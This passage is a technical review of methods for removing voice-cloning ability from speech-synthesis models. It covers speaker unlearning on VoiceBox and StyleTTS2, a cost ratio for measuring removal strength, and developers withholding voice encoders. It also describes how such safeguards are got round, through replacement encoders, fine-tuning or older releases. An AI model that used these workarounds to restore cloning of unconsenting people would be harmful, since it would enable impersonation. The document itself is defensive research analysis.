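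Bogen and colleagues make a related point about whole systems. A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to be able to identify him, so the system keeps information about him even if the image model doesn't. The same is true of TruS, which needs stored voice embeddings of the people who have opted out. Applying the point to the weights of a single network is an inference from the VoiceBox results, and neither Bogen and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues claim to have shown it. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier on the altered model's activations and see whether it can pick out the forget speakers.

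Even if the argument is right, a system can recognise a voice without being able to produce it, as a bank's voice check does. But VoiceBox can still clone strangers after the change, so it keeps a general rule for turning a clip into a matching voice, and the forget speaker looks like an exception. The 2026 experiments support this reading. When Kim and colleagues used Teacher-Guided Unlearning on a second person, the first person's SIM rose from 0.164 to 0.612, although the new training included no recordings of the first person. The researchers attribute this to the training that preserves cloning for retained speakers, since nothing in the new training maintained the earlier exception.

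The argument doesn't apply to a model limited to an approved list of voices. Such a model can treat all unfamiliar voices the same way, so it could completely lose the general rule that a model blocking only named people has to keep.

### Measuring a removal by the cost of undoing it

Few changes to a network will be pure removal or pure suppression, so it helps to have a measure of degree. Bogen and colleagues expect that authorities applying privacy law would judge a suppression method by how difficult it is to extract the suppressed information afterwards. The same idea gives a working definition for voice cloning. A removal is as strong as the data, compute and skill needed to restore the ability, compared with what it would take to build that ability in a similar model that never had it:

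strength = cost to restore / cost to build

If building the ability from scratch takes 1,000 hours of computing and restoring it takes 10, the strength is 0.01, and starting from the altered weights saves the user 99% of the computing. A strength of 1 means restoring the ability takes as much computing as building it from scratch. A value above 1 means the model is harder to teach than one that never had the ability, which is what the fourth aim, preventing retraining, requires.

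Data, compute and skill have no common unit, so each needs its own ratio. Skill is the least stable of the three, because one expert can publish a tool that lets everyone else skip the difficult part. The definition also depends on what counts as restoring voice cloning, so a researcher has to state whose voices the model should copy, from how much audio, and what SIM and WER it should reach.

In a simple case, a developer publishes a model that takes speaker embeddings but withholds the encoder that makes them. Users can't supply a clip, but the published weights can still turn an embedding into a voice. Restoring cloning would require only a compatible encoder, while building it from nothing would also require a speech generator trained on many voices. The strength should therefore be well below 1, though how far below depends on how hard the encoder is to replace. If a compatible encoder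 is already public, the strength is close to zero.

The right comparison is less obvious for a forgotten speaker, but a better one than a model that never trained on the person is a speech model without zero-shot cloning that somebody trains further on the person's recordings. The exact retraining experiment shows that a model that never trained on the person can clone them anyway, so building the ability would take no effort. Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025 when they considered attempts to reverse their method. They argued that an attacker with enough recordings could get similar results from any model without zero-shot cloning, so the altered VoiceBox would offer little advantage.

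That would put the strength near 1, but the 2026 result suggests a much lower figure, because most of the first speaker's similarity came back during 10,000 training steps aimed at someone else. VoiceBox needed no recordings of the first speaker beyond the clip that any user supplies, whereas the comparison model would have needed them for training, so the strength of the removal was zero when measured by training data from that person.

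A model trained on one voice never had the ability to copy others, so restoring that ability is the same task as building it, and the strength is exactly 1. The work involved depends on what kind of cloning the user wants. Zero-shot cloning takes a lot of work to build, whereas adapting the model to one person may take only recordings of that person and some further training. A developer could therefore remove zero-shot cloning completely, with a strength of 1, and still publish a model that is easy to adapt to a single victim.

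### Why removal has to come before the first release

The strength of a removal depends on how much effort the easiest way of restoring the ability takes. If an earlier version of the model is public and can clone voices, people can simply download it, so the removal has almost no strength whatever the developer does to the new weights. The same is true if the developer started from another group's public model that can already clone voices. If the developer now withholds part of the model, such as the encoder, an old release can also undo that by including a compatible copy.

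In the 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues require the provider to discard earlier checkpoints and the recordings of the speaker to be forgotten once it has processed a request. A company that hosts its model can do this, but one that has published its weights can delete only its own copies.

This matters most for named people, because their requests tend to come late. The 2026 paper assumes that requests arrive one at a time over a model's life, and many people will learn only after a model's release that it can imitate them. The developer can block their voices in the next version, but anyone can still imitate them with the old one, so the block only keeps imitators from using the new version's improvements. By contrast, a developer can choose an approved list before the first release, without knowing who will later object.

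In 2025, Kim and colleagues hoped that unlearning would allow wider access to models that developers keep closed for fear of misuse. In their more cautious 2026 paper, they assume an honest provider that carries out each unlearning request on its own model, and they leave open whether the voices would stay forgotten if someone attacked weights that the provider had released.

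## Training a model to forget named speakers

A developer that acts before its first release still has to change how the model responds to a few people's clips without changing how it responds to everyone else's. The most detailed attempts are on VoiceBox, where the same layers handle both the voice and the words, and on StyleTTS2, where a separate part of the network handles the voice. In both cases, researchers trained the model to generate speech in someone else's voice when given a clip of a speaker it was meant to forget.

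### VoiceBox's training loss

A loss is the error that training reduces. VoiceBox's flow-matching loss compares the direction v that the network predicts with the correct one, x1 − x0, where x0 is the noise and x1 the real spectrogram. The network makes its prediction from the text y, the visible audio c and the blend w = (1 − t)·x0 + t·x1, so the loss is

L = average of | m ⊙ [(x1 − x0) − v(w, y, c)] |²

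Here m is a grid with 1 where the audio is hidden and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry, so only errors in the hidden stretch count. For example, if one entry of the spectrogram has x0 = 0.2, x1 = 1.0 and t = 0.5, the network receives 0.6 and should predict 0.8. If it predicts 0.5, the squared error is 0.09.

The hidden and visible audio come from the same person, so the network can lower its error by copying the voice in c. If the software replaced x1 with audio of a different person speaking the same text, the same loss would train the network not to copy the voice in c, but that replacement audio is difficult to find.

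### Two sources of replacement voices

A replacement has to match the forget speaker's recording in timing as well as words, because VoiceBox receives its text aligned to the audio frame by frame. Two people reading the same sentence hold its sounds for different lengths of time, so their recordings don't naturally align, as Kim and colleagues point out in their conference slides. In 2025 they proposed two ways to address this problem.

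Sample-Guided Unlearning joins a real recording of a forget speaker to one of a retained speaker, along with both texts, and hides all of the retained speaker's part. VoiceBox then has to fill in the retained speaker's voice with only the forget speaker's voice as context. This avoids the need for matching timing, but VoiceBox has audio on only one side of the gap, where it normally has audio on both. Hiding a passage that spans the join would not help, because the model might learn the abrupt change in tempo and rhythm between the two speakers.

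Teacher-Guided Unlearning generates the replacement speech instead. It uses two copies of VoiceBox, a teacher with fixed weights and a student that is trained. The teacher generates speech from the text without a reference clip, so the voice depends on the starting noise. The student receives the same text with a clip of the speaker to be forgotten, and is trained to produce the teacher's speech. Because the teacher's voice is different each time, the student has no single substitute voice to learn.

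If x̄ is the teacher's speech and c_f is the visible audio from the forget speaker, the forget loss is

L_forget = average of | m ⊙ [(x̄ − x0) − v(w̄, y, c_f)] |²

where w̄ = (1 − t)·x0 + t·x̄. For retained speakers, the student continues with VoiceBox's ordinary training on their real speech x_r:

L_retain = average of | m ⊙ [(x_r − x0) − v(w_r, y, c_r)] |²

The total combines the two:

L_total = λ·L_retain + (1 − λ)·L_forget

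Kim and colleagues state that λ is 0.2, which gives forgetting a weight of 0.8 in their published formula. But in their appendix they describe drawing forget samples only 20 percent of the time, and in their 2026 experiments they report that the released configuration uses eight retained samples for every two forget samples. If λ is meant to describe this mixture, 0.2 should be the weight on the forget loss, and the published formula has the two weights swapped.

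The software might also apply the published weights on top of the sampling. If it weights each sample and then averages over all of them, retention contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and forgetting contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the two count equally. It is unclear from the papers which reading is right. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code, since a four-to-one emphasis on forgetting could damage retained voices much more than a four-to-one emphasis on retention.

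### What happened to the ten voices

For their main experiment in 2025, Kim and colleagues picked ten forget speakers at random from LibriHeavy, the collection of English speech on which they had trained VoiceBox. They considered only speakers with between 440 and 4,603 seconds of audio, the middle half of the collection by amount of audio. The ten had about 20 minutes each on average, and all but five minutes of that went into training. The test clips lasted three seconds. The retained speakers in the test came from LibriSpeech and were absent from VoiceBox's training data, so their scores measure whether the model can still clone new voices.

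Besides the two guided methods, the researchers tried two standard unlearning methods, gradient ascent and KL maximisation. (Retraining without the ten people had already failed to stop VoiceBox from imitating them.)

| Method | SIM, forget | SIM, retained | WER, forget | WER, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered VoiceBox | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
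| KL maximisation | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2 | 5.2 |
| Sample-Guided Unlearning | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Teacher-Guided Unlearning did best on every measure. It lowered the similarity score for the ten forget speakers to 0.169, within the usual range for two different people, and lowered the retained speakers' score by only 0.018. Sample-Guided Unlearning suppressed the ten voices almost as well but reduced the retained speakers' similarity by about a fifth, probably because its training task was one-sided.

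Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the flow-matching loss on forget speakers' recordings. This loss is a squared error, which has no maximum, so the training has no natural end point. It also doesn't target the voice specifically, because garbling the words raises the error too. For this method, Kim and colleagues used only the forget speakers' recordings, with nothing to protect other voices. SIM fell to about 0.4 for both the forget speakers and the other speakers, so the model had mostly become worse at speaking and cloning in general.

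KL maximisation has a protective term but suffers from the same problem. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The method trains a student to stay close to the original model's output for retained speakers and move away from it for forget speakers:

L_KL = λ·KL(retained) − (1 − λ)·KL(forget)

The subtracted term can grow without limit, so the model learned to produce noise, which is a very effective way to differ from a person's speech. For both methods, the researchers tried four learning rates, which control how far the weights move at each step, and used the smallest, one ten-thousandth of the peak rate for Teacher-Guided Unlearning. The model still produced noise. The guided methods avoid this by giving the model a specific target, clear speech in another voice, and a loss that is lowest when the model produces it.

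### How much training it takes

The main experiment used 145,000 training steps, 29 percent of the 500,000 used to train VoiceBox originally. SIM for the forget speakers fell sharply within the first tenth of these steps. SIM for retained speakers fell at the same time, and the remaining steps gradually restored it.

A smaller experiment by Kim and colleagues fits this pattern. They trained another VoiceBox on LibriTTS, a different speech collection, and made it forget ten people in only 10,000 steps. SIM fell from 0.503 to 0.184 for forget speakers and from 0.610 to 0.548 for retained speakers. The drop for retained speakers was 10 percent, compared with 3 percent in the main experiment. The shorter training may have left damage unrepaired, but the different data could also explain part of the gap.

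The results barely changed with the number of people forgotten. SIM for the forgotten speakers was 0.164 with one person, 0.159 with three and 0.169 with ten, while the retained speakers' score stayed between 0.624 and 0.631. The researchers conclude that the method scales well. But the model that forgot ten people was trained for 145,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for the models that forgot one or three. The method can therefore remove ten people, but these results don't establish how fast the training needed grows with the number of people.

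Even the short version takes a lot of computing time. In 2026, Kim and colleagues measured 29 hours on two A100 processors for a single request of 10,000 steps. Part of that time goes to the teacher, which must generate a complete utterance for every forget sample, and each utterance takes 32 passes through the network.

### Listeners, similar voices and strangers to the model

Twenty-five listeners also rated how similar the cloned voices were to the speakers, from 1 (not similar at all) to 5 (very similar). For forget speakers, the unaltered model's clones scored 4.44 and the altered model's attempts scored 1.28. For retained speakers, the altered model scored 4.67, slightly above the unaltered model's 4.47. The listeners noticed no loss of sound quality for retained speakers, but on a scale from −3 to 3 they rated the replacement voices for forget speakers 0.45 points worse than the unaltered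 model's clones.

The listener ratings are better evidence than SIM alone because they don't depend on a speaker encoder. The listeners were adults aged 20 to 45 with no expertise in speech synthesis, and they presumably didn't know the speakers. A relative of a forget speaker might notice traces of accent or phrasing that a stranger would miss, so the ratings don't directly measure whether the output could deceive the speaker's family.

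Blocking the cloning of one person's voice could also block it for people who sound similar and never asked for that. Teacher-Guided Unlearning largely avoided this in the test on similar-sounding retained speakers, but Sample-Guided Unlearning lowered SIM for the same clips from 0.637 to 0.411. That drop of 0.226 is much larger than its average drop of 0.126 across all retained speakers, which suggests that it blocked more than the ten forget speakers' voices.

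In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, Teacher-Guided Unlearning also blocked one person from outside VoiceBox's training data, and retained speakers kept a score of 0.630. The result covers only one person, but it contradicts Lee and colleagues, who write that the method cannot handle people the model never trained on. Their objection is partly right in practice, because each new request requires recordings of the person and another round of training, and most people who opt out will not be in the training data.

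### Does the replacement voice vary?

A low SIM doesn't show that the replacement voice varies at random, so Kim and colleagues devised a measure called spk-ZRF, short for speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting. For each test sentence, the altered model speaks with a reference clip and the original model speaks without one. A speaker encoder turns both outputs into embeddings, and a function called softmax rescales each embedding into positive numbers that add up to 1, like a set of probabilities. If these are p and q, and M is their average, the difference between them is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

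JSD = ½·KL(p, M) + ½·KL(q, M)

The score is 1 minus the average Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) over all sentences. According to the researchers, a score near 1 means the altered model's voices are about as random as the original model's when it is given no clip.

On the speakers to be forgotten, the unaltered model scored 0.846, Sample-Guided Unlearning 0.866 and Teacher-Guided Unlearning 0.871. KL maximisation scored 0.810, below the unaltered model, so the measure detects a failure that SIM misses. On retained speakers, Teacher-Guided Unlearning matched the original score of 0.857, as it should.

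The spk-ZRF scores fall in a narrow range, though, and mean little outside a single experiment. When Lee and colleagues applied the metric to F5-TTS, the unaltered model scored 0.925 on the forget speakers while still cloning their voices. That was higher than the score of any VoiceBox model that had undergone unlearning.

A more basic problem is that spk-ZRF compares each output with one random voice, so it measures closeness to random voices rather than variety. Suppose voices were single numbers scattered around an average with a variance of 1. The squared distance between two random voices would average 2, while the squared distance between a random voice and a fixed voice at the average would average only 1. JSD behaves roughly like a squared distance when the two distributions are close. A model that always answered in one average-sounding voice could therefore score better than a model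 that varied its voice, even though spk-ZRF was meant to detect such predictable behaviour.

Other evidence does suggest that the output voices vary. Kim and colleagues plotted the embeddings of outputs for eight forget speakers on a two-dimensional map. After either guided method, outputs for different forget speakers were mixed together, whereas retained speakers' outputs after Teacher-Guided Unlearning formed tight clusters around their own voices. If each forget speaker had been given a fixed substitute voice, their outputs would have formed clusters too. A direct test would generate many outputs from one clip and compare them with each other.

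### Guidance and side effects

The 0.169 result also depends on how the software runs the model. VoiceBox uses classifier-free guidance, which combines two predictions at each step, one made with the text and clip and one made without either:

v̂ = (1 + α)·v(with text and clip) − α·v(with neither)

A larger α strengthens the influence of the text and clip. The main results used α = 0.7. With guidance off (α = 0), SIM rose to 0.265 for forget speakers and fell to 0.552 for retained speakers. The forget speakers' score is still below the 0.32 limit the 2026 paper uses for failure, but well above 0.17, the upper quartile for real recordings of different people.

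Kim and colleagues take the increase in the forget speaker's score as a sign that the model relies more on the clip without guidance. But that alone should also have raised retained speakers' scores, which fell. More likely, the training left some of the forget speaker's voice in the prediction and the usual guidance setting partly hides it, but nobody has tested this. The increase doesn't restore cloning, but it shows that developers should test a removal under several generation settings before publishing weights, because users can choose their own.

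Unlearning also worsened the speech VoiceBox generates without a clip. The researchers measured how natural and varied this speech was using the Fréchet Speech Distance, a statistical comparison between generated and real speech. Two sets of real recordings were 164.4 apart. Unaltered VoiceBox scored 170.2 and the unlearned model 177.8, so the gap above the real-speech baseline more than doubled, from 5.8 to 13.4. Unlearning had less effect on editing recordings. When the model replaced a noisy stretch of someone's speech with clean audio, SIM fell from 0.666 to 0.641 and word error rate rose by 0.1 points.

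### The same method on F5-TTS

The inventors developed both guided methods on VoiceBox. Lee and colleagues, a separate group, used the released code to apply them to F5-TTS, which also generates speech with flow matching. Teacher-Guided Unlearning took 430 hours of training and lowered the forget speakers' SIM only from 0.657 to 0.510, while retained speakers' SIM fell almost as much, from 0.678 to 0.549. That left a gap of 0.039 between forget and retained speakers, compared with 0.462 on VoiceBox. Sample-Guided Unlearning took 48 hours and lowered SIM to 0.106 for forget speakers, but also to 0.290 for retained speakers, so the model could no longer clone anyone properly.

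Lee and colleagues were proposing a rival method, TruS, and may have spent less effort tuning the older methods for a new model. They also used different training data, the English part of a large multilingual collection called Emilia. These differences could explain some of the poor performance, but a developer applying the older methods to another model would face them too. Until someone finds the cause, the VoiceBox results are weak evidence that Teacher-Guided Unlearning would work on another model, even a similar one.

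### Redirecting voices in StyleTTS2

Lertpetchpun and colleagues retrained only the part of StyleTTS2 that produces the style vector, a diffusion model, for 60,000 steps. They froze the rest of StyleTTS2, which helps protect its ability to pronounce words.

Each training example starts with a clip of a retained speaker and a target style vector for that person. Half the time, the software swaps the clip for one from a forget speaker and leaves the target unchanged. The diffusion model thereby learns to answer a forget speaker's clip with the style of a randomly chosen retained speaker. If z is its output and z_target is the target, the loss is

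L_poison = | z − z_target |²

The name comes from data poisoning, which means training a model on misleading examples to spoil a particular behaviour. In the teacher-guided version, the target is the output of a frozen copy of the original diffusion model given the retained speaker's clip. The encoder-guided version takes its target directly from the style encoder, and it usually separated the two groups better. Lertpetchpun and colleagues believe that the teacher adds its own errors to the target, and that a student of the same size gains little from imitating it.

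Both versions tell the diffusion model where to send a forget speaker's voice, but neither penalises it for staying near the original. The researchers therefore tried adding a triplet loss, which compares the output with the target and with z_neg, the style vector of a forget speaker:

L_triplet = max(0, | z − z_target |² − | z − z_neg |² + 0.3)

If the output's squared distance is 0.2 from the target and 0.4 from the forget speaker, the loss is 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.1, and training pushes the output away from the forget speaker. If the second distance reaches 0.5 while the first stays at 0.2, the loss is zero and no longer pushes the output away. Training applies this loss only to forget speakers' clips.

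The main tests used speakers from StyleTTS2's training data, which the researchers consider the harder case. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation between the speakers to be forgotten and those to be retained.

| Method | AUC, 1 speaker | AUC, 15 speakers | AUC, 100 speakers | Forget WER, 1 speaker | Forget WER, 15 speakers | Forget WER, 100 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered StyleTTS2 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 2.72 | 2.77 | 2.80 |
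| Teacher-guided | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 2.62 | 2.74 | 2.80 |
| Teacher-guided with triplet loss | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 2.85 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Encoder-guided | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 3.00 | 2.85 | 2.91 |
| Encoder-guided with triplet loss | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 3.94 | 5.25 |

The best AUC falls from 0.95 when the model is trained to forget one speaker to 0.77 with 15 speakers and 0.64 with 100. An AUC of 0.64 means that a clone of a speaker the model was trained to forget scores higher than a clone of a retained speaker in about a third of pairings.

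The AUC of 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because the model's speech also got worse. Its word error rate on the forget speaker was 7.86 percent, nearly three times the original, and an automatic rating of naturalness fell from 4.27 to 3.38 out of 5. Its SIM for the forget speaker was 0.48, compared with 0.63 when a perfect filter substituted a real stranger's clip, so the triplet loss had pushed the output further from the forget speaker than a stranger's voice would be. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suspect that this push moved the style vector outside the range of natural voices, to values the decoder was not trained on. With one forget speaker from outside the training data, the same method reached a higher AUC of 0.99, but the naturalness rating fell to 2.29.

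This kind of damage raises AUC because broken speech doesn't resemble anyone. Results for the encoder-guided method without the triplet loss better show how well a model can answer in a clear, different voice. Its AUC barely changed between one forget speaker (0.79) and 15 (0.77), then fell to 0.57 with 100. With 100, the forget speakers had a SIM of 0.81 and the retained speakers 0.83, so the model was still cloning nearly everyone. Each one-speaker result comes from a single person, so choosing someone else might have given a noticeably different score.

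### Crowding, and what the worst case measures

Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute the drop at 100 people to crowding among speaker representations. When the model has only one speaker to forget, the triplet loss can push the output into any empty region nearby. With 100, many of the speakers' representations overlap, so moving away from one can mean moving towards another. The next training example may then push the output back.

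Crowding probably makes it harder for the model to learn which speakers to block, even without the triplet loss. Small changes in a clip usually produce small changes in a network's output. Blocking 100 people requires the diffusion model to change its response in many regions of voices, rather than one, with retained speakers in between. Errors at the edges of these regions affect both blocked and retained speakers, which is consistent with the retained speakers' loss of similarity in the 100-speaker test.

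Another worry is that the replacement voice might belong to someone else on the forget list. A model that answered every clip of one protected person in the voice of another would have a low SIM, yet it would still be imitating someone who had opted out. Lertpetchpun and colleagues therefore compare each output with all the other forget speakers and record the highest similarity. The average of these maximums is Max-FSSIM, for maximum Forget Set Similarity:

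Max-FSSIM = average over outputs of [ highest SIM to any other forget speaker ]

With 15 forget speakers, Max-FSSIM was 0.91 for the unaltered model and all four retrained versions. With 100, it was 0.94 for the unaltered model and between 0.91 and 0.95 for the retrained versions. All these scores are above the same-person threshold of 0.86. The researchers conclude that worst-case leakage of protected voices remains unsolved. *Targeted speaker poisoning framework in zero shot text to speech* (Trachu, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2026), another account of the same work, makes a more confident claim of "strong privacy for up to 15 speakers".

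The score of 0.91 is weak evidence of leakage. The perfect filter also scored 0.91 with 15 people and 0.94 with 100, even though it gave the unaltered model clips of people who were not on the forget list. With this verification model, a typical voice apparently has a close match among any 15 people, and the match gets closer as the list grows because the maximum is taken over more people. Only a score above the filter's would suggest a leak, and no retrained version scored more than 0.01 above it. These results therefore neither confirm nor rule out that the models leaked protected voices. The study did not use a listening test or a stricter verification model, either of which would be more informative.

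The claim about 15 speakers is also too strong, because an AUC of 0.77 means that a forget speaker's clone still scores higher than a retained speaker's in almost a quarter of pairings. The encoder-guided method reduced the average SIM for forget speakers from 0.88 to 0.74, while the perfect filter reached 0.63, so the method closed a little more than half of the gap between a clone and a stranger.

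### Would either method work for a long list?

VoiceBox forgot ten people almost as thoroughly as one, whereas the StyleTTS2 methods left considerable similarity even with one person unless they damaged the speech. The scores come from different speaker encoders, but the gap between forgotten and retained speakers was much clearer on VoiceBox. This may be because Kim and colleagues could adjust every layer that handles the voice, while Lertpetchpun and colleagues changed only the diffusion model. Neither group tested VoiceBox with 100 people or retrained all of StyleTTS2. Those tests would help separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

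The type of model may matter too. Teacher-Guided Unlearning needs a teacher that can speak in varied voices without a reference clip, which VoiceBox can already do. Kim and colleagues (2026) expect their general approach to carry over to other designs but leave tests on codec-based models such as VALL-E to future work.

A public opt-out list could easily exceed 100 names. At 29 hours per request, forgetting 1,000 people one at a time with Teacher-Guided Unlearning would take two A100 processors more than three years, and after each new request the model would again be able to clone some of the voices it had forgotten earlier. Processing people in batches would save time, but the developer would have to keep everyone's recordings until the next batch, including those of people who had asked it to delete them.

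## Removing the ability to copy any new voice

When a developer removes voices one person at a time, the list keeps growing, and each addition requires more training. The developer could instead aim for a model that speaks well in a list of approved voices and imitates no others. People who object to being cloned would not have to come forward or hand over recordings, because the restriction would already cover them.

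A developer could try to remove this ability by fine-tuning a cloning model on the approved voices, publishing it without the component that processes voice clips, training it to ignore clips of unapproved speakers, or training a new model only on the approved speakers.

### Fine-tuning to a fixed set of voices

To turn a cloning model into a fixed-voice model, a developer can train it further on recordings of the approved speakers, each labelled with the speaker's name, until the name alone produces the voice. The training error depends only on how well the model speaks in those voices, so training doesn't penalise the ability to produce others. A model that has learned from thousands of people can probably come close to most approved voices already, and if so, its weights don't need to change much.

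Alibaba's Qwen team has published models with and without voice cloning. Alibaba Cloud lists three variants of Qwen3-TTS: Base, which clones a voice from three seconds of audio; VoiceDesign, which creates a voice from a written description; and CustomVoice, which offers nine set voices. According to Qwen's page for the smaller CustomVoice model, users can adjust tone, rhythm and emotion with written instructions.

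*Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS* (Ronacher, 2026) reports that the weights of CustomVoice's transformer, the network that generates the speech, are nearly identical to those of Base, and that CustomVoice can still speak in a cloned voice. Ronacher, a programmer who wanted a narrator for a game, doesn't say how he compared the weights and gives no SIM for the clones. Still, a single success is enough to show that CustomVoice kept the ability to speak in voices outside its list.

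Qwen had little reason to remove cloning from CustomVoice, because it released the whole family, including Base, under a licence that permits commercial use and modification. CustomVoice is therefore not a failed safeguard, but it indicates what ordinary fixed-voice fine-tuning leaves behind when nobody is trying to remove anything.

According to Ronacher, only Base has a speaker encoder, the component that reads clips. CustomVoice lacks it but still has the part that can speak in a new voice. Leaving a component out of one model protects little if a closely related model includes it, so a developer has to judge the whole family together. CustomVoice may even add to the risk, because it follows instructions about delivery, and Base has no documented way to do that in a cloned voice.

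Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris, trained its conversational model Moshi to speak in one consistent voice. A conversational model receives the user's speech throughout, so it always has something like a reference clip to copy. Training on conversations that pair many users' voices with a single reply voice gives the model practice at not copying the user. Fine-tuning on labelled recordings doesn't provide that practice. But a steady voice in ordinary conversation only shows that the model rarely copies its users by accident. Someone who deliberately alters the weights might still get other voices out of it.

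### Withholding the encoder

A developer can also leave the generator's weights unchanged and withhold the encoder that turns a clip into numbers the generator can use. The developer runs the encoder on approved recordings and publishes the resulting numbers with the generator. Users can choose any of these voices but can't encode a new clip.

Kyutai, ByteDance (the company behind TikTok), Microsoft and Mistral have each released a model this way.

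| Model | Withheld part | Reason on the developer's pages | Voices available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyutai TTS 1.6B | Voice embedding model | To ensure consent and prevent abuse | Hundreds of ready-made voices, with more from volunteers |
| MegaTTS 3 (ByteDance) | Encoder of its audio compressor | Security | Ready-made voices, with more through a request queue |
| VibeVoice-Realtime (Microsoft) | Acoustic tokenizer | To stop users making their own embeddings | Ready-made voices, with others on request |
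| Voxtral TTS (Mistral) | Encoder of its codec | None on the model's page | 20 preset voices |

Kyutai (2025) wrote that it was withholding cloning to prevent abuse, and it says on its project page that it wants people's voices cloned only with their consent. It also considered a watermark but rejected the idea because users can easily deactivate one in an open model. In its early experiments, simply encoding and decoding the audio with its own codec, Mimi, also removed every watermark that existing text-to-speech systems use. Withholding the encoder leaves users with nothing to deactivate, although somebody can build a replacement encoder.

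ByteDance publishes model weights but checks new voices itself. Researchers can submit clips of up to 24 seconds, and if the company finds no safety problem with a voice, it publishes a file of the numbers that represent it. This is stricter than letting anyone run the encoder, but once the file is public, people who never went through the check can use it to generate any speech in that voice.

Microsoft's *VibeVoice* page also describes two other safeguards, an audible disclaimer and a hidden watermark in every recording. A copy of the project's code page, *VibeVoice*, gives a second reason for supplying ready-made voices, which is that the model starts speaking sooner. Developers can therefore withhold an encoder for speed as well as safety.

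Mistral's motive is harder to judge. It may have wanted to prevent impersonation, to sell customisation, or both. Its download page, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, advertises "easy adaptation to new voices" but directs people who want a custom voice to the company's own AI Studio. The *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603* guide from vLLM, a software project that helps people run the model, is more explicit, warning that a request with a reference clip fails because the public weights omit the encoder.

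Readers can also easily miss that the open weights lack the encoder. Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) says that the model can adapt to a voice from three seconds of audio, and only near the end describes the open weights as a model "with several reference voices". The Decoder's *Mistral's first open-weight TTS model Voxtral clones voices from three seconds* reports both the cloning and the download without mentioning the missing encoder.

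### What the published generators can still do

Withholding an encoder leaves the generator unchanged, so the approved voices aren't damaged, but the generator also keeps whatever it has learned about speaking in unfamiliar voices.

Microsoft reports a zero-shot speaker similarity (SIM) of 0.695 for VibeVoice-Realtime on LibriSpeech, higher than the 0.662 it lists for VoiceBox. In Mistral's listening test, people preferred Voxtral's clones to those of Flash v2.5, a model from the speech company ElevenLabs, in 68.4 percent of comparisons. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* cautions that this is the company's own figure. Both results required the encoder, so users can't repeat them with the download alone, but most of the network behind them is public. Voxtral's codec has about 300 million parameters, split evenly between encoder and decoder,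 so the missing encoder is less than 4 percent of the full system.

A replacement encoder has to produce numbers in the format the generator was trained on, so an encoder from an unrelated model won't normally work. But *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning* reports that an outside developer's encoder has restored cloning in MegaTTS 3, and rates the result as good for some purposes but far from the best available. An outside developer has also published a workaround for Voxtral TTS.

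The evidence for VibeVoice-Realtime is weaker. *VibeVoice-Embed* packages the acoustic encoder of VibeVoice-1.5B, a larger model in the same family, as a separate model with 344 million parameters. This confirms that the larger model's encoder is public, but not that VibeVoice-Realtime can use its output. The larger model may be more useful to an impersonator anyway, since it accepts voice samples directly.

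Kyutai has since released models that can clone voices. According to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page, its Pocket TTS of January 2026 has only 100 million parameters, runs in real time on an ordinary processor and clones a voice from any recording when users run it locally. Users must log in on Kyutai's *Pocket TTS* page and accept terms that forbid cloning without consent, but Kyutai doesn't withhold a component. Another public Kyutai model, which only speaks English, clones a voice by continuing a clip of it. Kyutai reports a similarity score of 74 for this model, close to the 77.1 it reports for its main model's English speech. Someone who wants to imitate a voice with Kyutai's technology therefore no longer needs the encoder that Kyutai withheld in 2025.

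Withholding the original encoder mainly prevents zero-shot cloning, even if no one builds a replacement. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) describes a commercial feature in which further training on one person's recordings produces an embedding that replaces the encoder's output. This shows that a generator can speak in a new person's voice without an encoder when it generates speech. However, MiniMax had its own complete system to work with, so it's unclear how well the method would work for an outsider.

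The *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* describes giving a trained model a second way to receive a voice. The model could already clone from clips after 375,000 training steps, and it learned to accept speaker embeddings as well in another 60,000, or 16 percent as many. This supports the idea that teaching a model a new way to receive voices takes less training than teaching it to clone in the first place. It doesn't show how much training it would take to replace a withheld encoder, because the developers had all the weights and the model could still use clips.

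Withholding an encoder is therefore a reasonable way to deter casual impersonators, and it takes the developer almost no effort. But it is a weak way to remove voice cloning, because impersonators may need little effort to get around it once somebody has shared a replacement encoder.

### How far the voice and the words share weights

A deeper removal has to change the generator, which is harder the more the weights that copy a voice also produce the words. Voxtral TTS, for example, uses a codec designed to separate voice from words. For each frame of audio, the codec produces one semantic token, which mainly describes what the speaker is saying, and 36 acoustic tokens, which mainly describe how it sounds. Mistral trained the semantic token to match the internal representations of Whisper, a speech recogniser.

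The semantic token can take 8,192 values and each acoustic token 21, so the information in a frame is at most

log₂ 8,192 + 36 × log₂ 21 ≈ 13 + 158 = 171 bits

The semantic token accounts for only about 8 percent of this, and the acoustic tokens account for the rest. To remove cloning, a developer has to remove the connection between the acoustic tokens in the clip and the ones in the output. Deleting the acoustic tokens themselves would leave the model with no detailed sound to play, even for approved voices.

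That connection runs through the same layers that process the words. Voxtral converts the 37 tokens for each frame of the clip into vectors and adds them up, so each frame enters the main network as one vector. This network has 3.4 billion parameters and also processes the text. Its output for each frame determines the next semantic token and guides a smaller network of 390 million parameters that generates the acoustic tokens. The main network therefore holds about 90 percent of the generator's parameters and handles both voice and words, and no layer in it exists only to copy the speaker.

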